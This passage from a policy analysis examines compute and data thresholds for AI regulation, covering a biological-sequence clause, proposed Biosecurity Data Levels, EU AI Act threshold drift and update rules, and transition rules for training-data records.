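"Primarily" presumably means more than half, but the order did not specify whether to measure distinct sequences, tokens processed or compute. More seriously, Epoch AI pointed out that a large model can train on a lot of biological data without that data being the majority. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically processes around ten trillion tokens. If the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases average 200 amino acids, and each amino acid is one token, all of them together come to 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the total. Such a model could learn from more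 protein data than any specialised model of the time without its developer having to report anything.

A better clause would count only the operations spent on biological data. In this example, 14% of 10^25 is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the 10^23 threshold. Adding ordinary text to the dataset would then make no difference. The developer could calculate the figure easily because it already has to choose how much of each source to use.

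Few models came near the clause while it was in force:

| Model | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Over the biological threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B | Proteins | 10^22 or more | No |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA, 2.4 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^23, by 6ND | Too close to tell |
| Galactica-120B | Scientific text with some biological databases | Over 10^23 | Probably not, as biology was a minority |
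| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA, 9.3 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^24, by 6ND | Yes, but released after the order's repeal |

xTrimoPGLM-100B came from Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese company, and finished training about four months before Biden signed the order. In July 2024, it was still the only model that Heim and Koessler knew of above the threshold. Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The 6ND figures for Evo 2 are rough, since the formula describes a different type of network, and a small error could put the 7-billion-parameter version on either side of the line.

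Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the clause made sense. A compute threshold for a particular field works only if compute predicts capability in that field and few developers exceed the threshold. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. A threshold low enough to cover them would cover many laboratories. The case for a threshold is stronger for large models trained on biological sequences the way language models are trained on text. For example, xTrimoPGLM-100B beat smaller models on most tests, although there was still little research on how such models improve with scale.

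Later figures suggest that a threshold of 10^23 would still select very few models. *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, a 2025 survey of more than 360 biological models by Villalobos and Atanasov for Epoch AI, found that compute and dataset sizes grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that. Fewer than 3% of the models had any safeguards, such as filtered data or access controls. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards, so a high threshold would select the developers most likely to take precautions already.

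Nothing has replaced the clause. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois set a threshold of 10^26 operations, with no lower threshold for biology. Federal policy has put more weight on a later step, screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomes the recognition of this screening as a key safeguard against AI-enabled biological risks. Screening can stop a dangerous order whatever model the customer used, but it doesn't record what data the model was trained on.

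### Grading biological data by hazard

Bloomfield and colleagues would attach duties to the data before anyone trains a model. Their proposal, published in February 2026, sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI system could be expected to learn from them:

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
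| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Properties of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Only for people with verified identities |
| BDL-3 | Properties of viruses from families likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

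In the secure environments, researchers would bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. A developer that trained a model on highly hazardous data in a secure environment might have to leave the model's parameters there. These environments have not yet handled large AI training runs, which would need special computing clusters.

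An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules. Scientists would grade a project's data before starting to collect it, and a committee would check the grade by a fixed deadline. The scientists could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would also apply to private companies, whereas many American research rules bind only institutions with government grants. The controls would lift for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because sharing data quickly can then save lives.

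This scheme does not depend on compute, so a student with one graphics card would need the same permission as a large company. The duty also begins before the data exist, which avoids the problem of a developer crossing a compute threshold after its records are gone. The logs belong to whoever supplies the data, so a regulator would not have to rely on the developer's account.

The scheme's main weakness is that it covers only new data, and the viral sequences that restored some of Evo 2's missing abilities were already available. The grades are also based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more hazardous than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements, and that their levels would need revision if this approach generalises. Data also crosses borders easily, so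 other countries with large biology programmes would need similar rules.

The commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model might be able to do if its dataset is proprietary or state-controlled. For such datasets, a grading rule would help only if the owner graded the data honestly or an inspector could see it.

The approach suits pathogen data because making the data takes expertise and money, and relatively few laboratories do it. It would not work well for novels or personal details, which are already on millions of websites. A rule that covered anyone training on such data, regardless of compute, would apply to almost everyone who trains a language model.

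### Four triggers compared

The table applies four possible triggers to three real models and one hypothetical model. The token threshold and the rule for hazardous data are illustrative.

| Trigger | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B | Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Small model trained on BDL-4 data | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | No | No | Chip logs and cloud bills |
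| More than 10 trillion tokens | Yes | Yes | No | No | Count the files, or estimate from compute and parameters |
| Any BDL-3 or BDL-4 data | Only if its dataset contains some | Only if its dataset contains some | No, by its developers' account | Yes | Suppliers' access logs, or a search of the whole dataset |
| More than 10^23 FLOP and primarily biological sequences | No | No | Yes | No | Chip logs and a random sample of the data |

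The token threshold is the weakest option. It covers one more model than the compute threshold does, but it is easier to manipulate, and outsiders without the files have to estimate the token count from compute anyway.

The other data conditions differ in how hard they are to check. A random sample can show whether a dataset is primarily biological, but it can easily miss rare hazardous data, so showing that a dataset contains none requires searching every file. This second test best matches the danger but is the hardest to apply to a finished dataset. It is practical mainly where suppliers control access from the start, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

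A compute threshold is still useful for data that is widely available and only somewhat hazardous, such as the viral genomes in BDL-1. A law could require a report from anyone who uses more than a set number of operations to train on them, since requiring one from every student who downloads them would achieve very little. The rule would not apply to Evo 2 as released, because its training data excluded these viruses, but it would apply to a company that trained a similar model with them included.

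## Keeping the threshold current

The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold has stayed the same since legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Over those three years, developers have learned to build equally capable models with less compute, while the largest training runs have grown many times over. The threshold therefore covers a different group of models each year.

### Why a fixed figure drifts

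Algorithmic efficiency is the main reason to lower a threshold. Better training methods, model designs and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same compute in 2023. Erben and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, though the 95% range is wide, at 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predict text, which is only indirectly related to the harm they could do.

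To get a better estimate, researchers would have to train frontier-sized models repeatedly, leaving out one technique each time, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. They raise the possibility of regulators paying for a few targeted experiments of this kind.

Several other changes are reasons to raise the threshold. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, with larger clusters, longer training and better chips contributing about equally. Developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build bigger models instead of cheaper ones, so more and more models exceed any fixed threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold in the following months.

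The regulator has to keep up with the models above the threshold. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 people just before it gained its enforcement powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Its workload is also hard to plan for. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

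A threshold may also need to rise because society adapts. For example, a model's ability to find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix most of those flaws.

| What changes | Estimate | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a given performance | Halves every 8 months (range 5–14) | Lower it |
| Compute of notable models | Grows 4–5 times a year | Raise it |
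| Price of computing | Falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year | Raise it, as more developers can afford to pass it |
| Society's defences | No measured rate | Raise it |
| Regulator's capacity | 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit in July 2026 | Raise it if models multiply faster than staff |

### Three years from 10^25

To keep covering models of the same capability, a threshold has to fall as fast as the compute they require:

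T = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

The adjusted threshold is T0 × 2^(−t/h), where T0 is the original threshold, t is the number of months since legislators set it, and h is the number of months in which the required compute halves. With h = 8, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls to 10^25 × 2^(−4.5), or about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, after 36 months.

A frontier-relative threshold instead keeps its position relative to the largest training runs:

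T = T0 × g^y

Here g is the factor by which training compute grows each year and y is the number of years. With g = 4.5 and y = 3, the threshold rises to 10^25 × 4.5^3, or about 9.1 × 10^26.

| Rule | Slow change | Central estimate | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant capability (compute halves every 14, 8 or 5 months) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^22 |
| Frontier-relative (compute grows 4, 4.5 or 5 times a year) | 6.4 × 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

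The central estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000. Even the two closest figures in the table differ by a factor of almost 400, so which way to move the threshold depends on its purpose, and better measurements of the rates would not settle it. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators mainly want to examine the first models to reach a new level of capability, and so learn "what is coming down the pipeline", or to cover every model at a particular level.

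The two rules also affect very different developers. Suppose a training run of 10^25 FLOP initially costs $7 million and the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.35 each year. After three years, a run that reaches the constant-capability threshold would cost about $126,000, while one that reaches the frontier-relative threshold would cost about $260 million. If legislators leave the threshold at 10^25, the cost of reaching it falls to $2.8 million over the same period, so the duties gradually extend to smaller companies.

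The frontier-relative calculation assumes that 10^25 FLOP was the right level in 2023 and that growth has continued at the same rate. A regulator could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, an example that Erben and colleagues give. If the leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, as EconoTimes reported in November, the threshold would be 10^26. The frontier-relative calculation gives a threshold nine times as high, which would leave only the very largest models in scope.

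Linking the threshold to actual runs causes other problems. Developers would not know the figure when they planned a model, and most keep their compute secret. Erben and colleagues also warn that a leading company could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. If it announced a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, and its own models between those figures would no longer be covered. A frontier-relative rule also does not account for efficiency, because the size of the largest run does not measure what smaller models can do.

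### Reinforcement learning and compute spent during use

Both formulas use training compute as a reasonable guide to capability, but developers have found ways to improve a model with little or no extra training compute. *Beyond Training* describes how a company can have a model try a problem many times, reason at greater length, or run inside a program that gives it tools and a memory. These methods require compute when someone uses the model, and the thresholds the paper reviews do not count this compute.

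A model can use a large amount of compute to answer a question without changing its training total. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it makes 100 attempts at a hard problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time, it uses about 10^18 operations, ten thousand times as many.

A new method of this kind could also disrupt a schedule for updating the threshold. In *Beyond Training*'s illustrative example, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP of training takes only 10^24 with more compute during use. To keep covering models with that ability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold a hundredfold at once. If ordinary efficiency gains halve the training compute needed every eight months, they would take about four and a half years to justify the same cut.

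Erben and colleagues would leave the compute used to run a model out of the threshold, because the companies that deploy the model decide how much to use. Another reason to leave it out of a trigger for data duties is that answering a question adds nothing to the training data. If the developer saves the answers and trains on them, they become synthetic data, and the developer should record where they came from.

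Reinforcement learning is different because it is part of training, so its compute counts toward the total. But it weakens the link between compute and the amount of data, since the model generates most of the text itself. The developer mainly supplies tasks and a way to score the attempts, and can use a lot of compute on a fairly small set of tasks. Those tasks may explain a new ability better than the trillions of tokens in the original dataset.

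Further training can also bring an old dataset into scope. Suppose a company trained an open model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025 and was exempt from documenting its data. In 2027 it adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is now above 10^25 FLOP, so EU law requires the company to document text it collected more than two years earlier.

Erben and colleagues accept that compute thresholds would stop working if developers mostly improved existing models with later training that uses little compute, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, says that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. It relies on other researchers' arguments and examples, and does not measure how much the link has weakened. A weaker link is a reason to set a low compute threshold for data record-keeping, because regulators can be less sure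 that models far below the frontier are harmless.

### Which rule suits data duties

How to update a threshold for data duties depends on the reason for the duty. If investigators need records to trace how a model acquired a dangerous ability, the constant-capability rule fits best. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous after another company trains a larger one, although better defences could reduce the danger. If the duty is an outside audit meant to learn about new risks from the most advanced models, a frontier-relative threshold makes more sense.

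Neither formula suits copyright or privacy. An author whose novel is in a dataset has the same complaint whether the model is the largest or the fiftieth largest. A rising threshold would exclude more of these complaints each year. A model trained with 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP uses 55 trillion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If the threshold for a disclosure duty rose with the frontier, the duty would eventually miss datasets larger than the 45 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

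If copyright disclosure has a compute threshold, the justification is the cost of disclosure to small developers. That cost might fall as record-keeping software improves, which would be a reason to lower the threshold, but it does not depend on growth in the compute used to train frontier models.

One figure cannot follow both rules, because under the central estimates the thresholds they produce move apart by a factor of about 13 a year. Suppose a legislator in December 2026 sets a single threshold for record-keeping and audits at the logarithmic midpoint between 4.4 × 10^23 and 9.1 × 10^26. That midpoint, 2 × 10^25, is about 45 times too high for one purpose and 45 times too low for the other. It is also only twice the current EU threshold, so leaving the EU figure unchanged can look like a sensible compromise even though it fits neither purpose.

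Three hypothetical models illustrate the effects of this compromise. The first was trained on laboratory protocols with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At the central efficiency estimate, it is about as capable as a model that would have taken 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, but its developer does not have to keep records. The second is an ordinary chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which now needs an audit the regulator has little reason to want. Only the third, a frontier model trained with 10^27 FLOP, is treated as the legislator intended.

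Separate figures would avoid this, but a record-keeping threshold that followed the constant-capability rule would keep falling and would soon cover developers that spend about as much on a training run as on one engineer. It would also cover older models whose developers had no reason to keep records. Erben and colleagues consider lowering a threshold a last resort because of these older models, and note that a law might have to exclude models developed before a certain date.

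A legislator could instead set the record-keeping threshold low at the start and leave it there. If the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 halves every eight months, it will fall to 10^23 FLOP in about May 2028. Until then, a fixed threshold of 10^23 would cover every new model of at least that capability, as far as compute predicts capability. The range of estimates for the halving time puts that date between September 2026 and September 2031, so someone would still have to check the threshold occasionally. But developers would have a stable figure for the duty they need to plan for earliest, while the regulator could change the audit threshold as often as it liked.

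California comes close to this arrangement. Its training-data law has no compute threshold, so the same developers would still have to publish data summaries if legislators raised the 10^26 figure in SB 53.

### The advice to raise the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold covers far more models than the 10 to 20 they want regulators to study, and that it includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, what new abilities recent models have shown, and whether training has become more efficient.

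One proposal is based on compute growing by a factor of four to five a year, which means it roughly doubles in six months. The threshold would have to rise at the same rate to select the same number of models until the next review. Starting from 10^26, it would reach about 2 × 10^26 after six months and 4–5 × 10^26 after a year. Under the proposal, regulators would also publish a range for future thresholds so that developers can plan.

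The study's summary recommends fixed reviews, but its detailed discussion leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent body of experts. Developers could time their training around fixed review dates, and a permanent body would build up more expertise. However, continuous assessment would give developers less certainty, since the threshold could change at any time.

The study's advice quickly became outdated. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, which already exceeds the study's target. McCandlish's statement that most 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP implies that the higher threshold would also miss many of the most capable models. The study relies on the Commission's power to designate such models individually, but each designation takes staff time that the higher threshold was meant to save.

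Following the study's advice on which models regulators should evaluate would also change who must document training data. Little would change for providers of closed models, who must document it anyway. Open models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would usually leave the systemic-risk tier. Those with a qualifying licence would then regain the open-source exception, so their providers would no longer have to document where the data came from and how they filtered it.

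An open model trained on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek's larger V4 model was, would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 51 billion active parameters and 10^26 at about 505 billion. After the change, a developer could release an open model with almost ten times as many active parameters as before without preparing the technical documentation.

None of the study's reasons for a higher threshold supports this result. The regulator reads the documentation only on request, so exempting open models saves it very little work. The datasets have not become less likely to contain pirated books or hazardous protocols. EU legislators could avoid the side effect by giving the open-source exception its own compute limit and keeping it at 10^25 or lower. The Commission probably could not do this alone, because its power covers the thresholds in Article 51, and the exception is in Article 53.

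### Who can change the figure

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which amends certain parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If the threshold were reviewed twice a year, one change might take effect only as the next review began.

The Commission must also adopt delegated acts when necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover a constant level of capability, but more efficient hardware brings more models above it and is a reason to raise it. Since the Act defines high-impact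 capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, its wording probably fits a rising threshold better.

In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

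In February 2026, the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 kept it at 10^25, and the Commission began enforcing the rules on 2 August.

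The Commission has reasons to delay. Raising the threshold would release some companies from safety duties just as enforcement began, and lowering it would add to the work of a small office. But if the Commission waits, developers have to prepare for rules that may soon stop applying to them.

The Commission can change the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models more easily because it is only in guidelines. The Commission said in its 2025 consultation text, reproduced by Open Future (2025), that it would update the guidelines as necessary. This criterion determines when most closed models need data records, so the Commission could extend or narrow those duties without a delegated act, but developers have less protection against a sudden change.

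| Threshold (FLOP) | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 | European Commission | Delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| EU, 10^23 | European Commission | New guidelines |
| California, 10^26 | State legislature | New law, with annual recommendations from a state department |
| New York and Illinois, 10^26 | State legislatures | New law |
| South Korea, 10^26 | Government | New presidential decree |

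California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but the legislature does not have to follow its advice. The Center for Data Innovation considers this weaker than the Commission's power and wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would solve part of the drift problem for audits, but not for record-keeping, which has to start before there is a model to test.

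The New York and Illinois laws carry the opposite risk. Their compute threshold is predictable, but it can stay in force for years after the reasons for it have changed. This matters less for data governance, because neither state ties a data duty to the threshold.

### Models that move in or out of scope

A new threshold also affects models that developers have already trained. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold but contains no transition rule, so the Commission would have to deal with these models in the delegated act or in guidance.

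The Act already gives older general-purpose models a grace period that ends in August 2027. According to a European Commission FAQ, it also exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market when their rules begin, until someone significantly modifies them.

A grace period works well for safety duties, because a company can test a finished model at any time, but it helps much less with data records. If the EU lowered its threshold to 10^24 FLOP, the provider of an open model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could run every required evaluation within a few months, but might never recover any records it had not kept.

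A lower threshold for record-keeping should therefore apply in full only to new models, and regulators should announce it before developers collect the data. Since developers may gather text a year before training, a year's notice is probably the minimum. For older models, regulators could ask for whatever records still exist and an explanation of any gaps, as the EU already allows for the public summary.

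Raising the threshold needs less notice, but companies may then delete useful records. Suppose a company documents the data for an open model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission then raises the threshold to 10^26. If the open-source exception applies again, the company no longer has to keep the documentation. It deletes the only list of the model's data sources, and three years later investigators find that the model gives unusually good advice on growing a pathogen.

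Keeping finished records costs very little, so a transition rule could end a company's duty to update them but still require the company to preserve them. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to keep their safety protocols for as long as the model was available plus five years, and the same period would suit data records.

Frequent reviews can also take a model out of scope. If the threshold doubles every six months, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would be in scope in January and out of scope in July. This does little harm if the duty is an annual audit, since the regulator moves on to larger models. For record-keeping, it would be better to base the duty on the threshold in force when the developer starts collecting data, so that later reviews affect only its next model.
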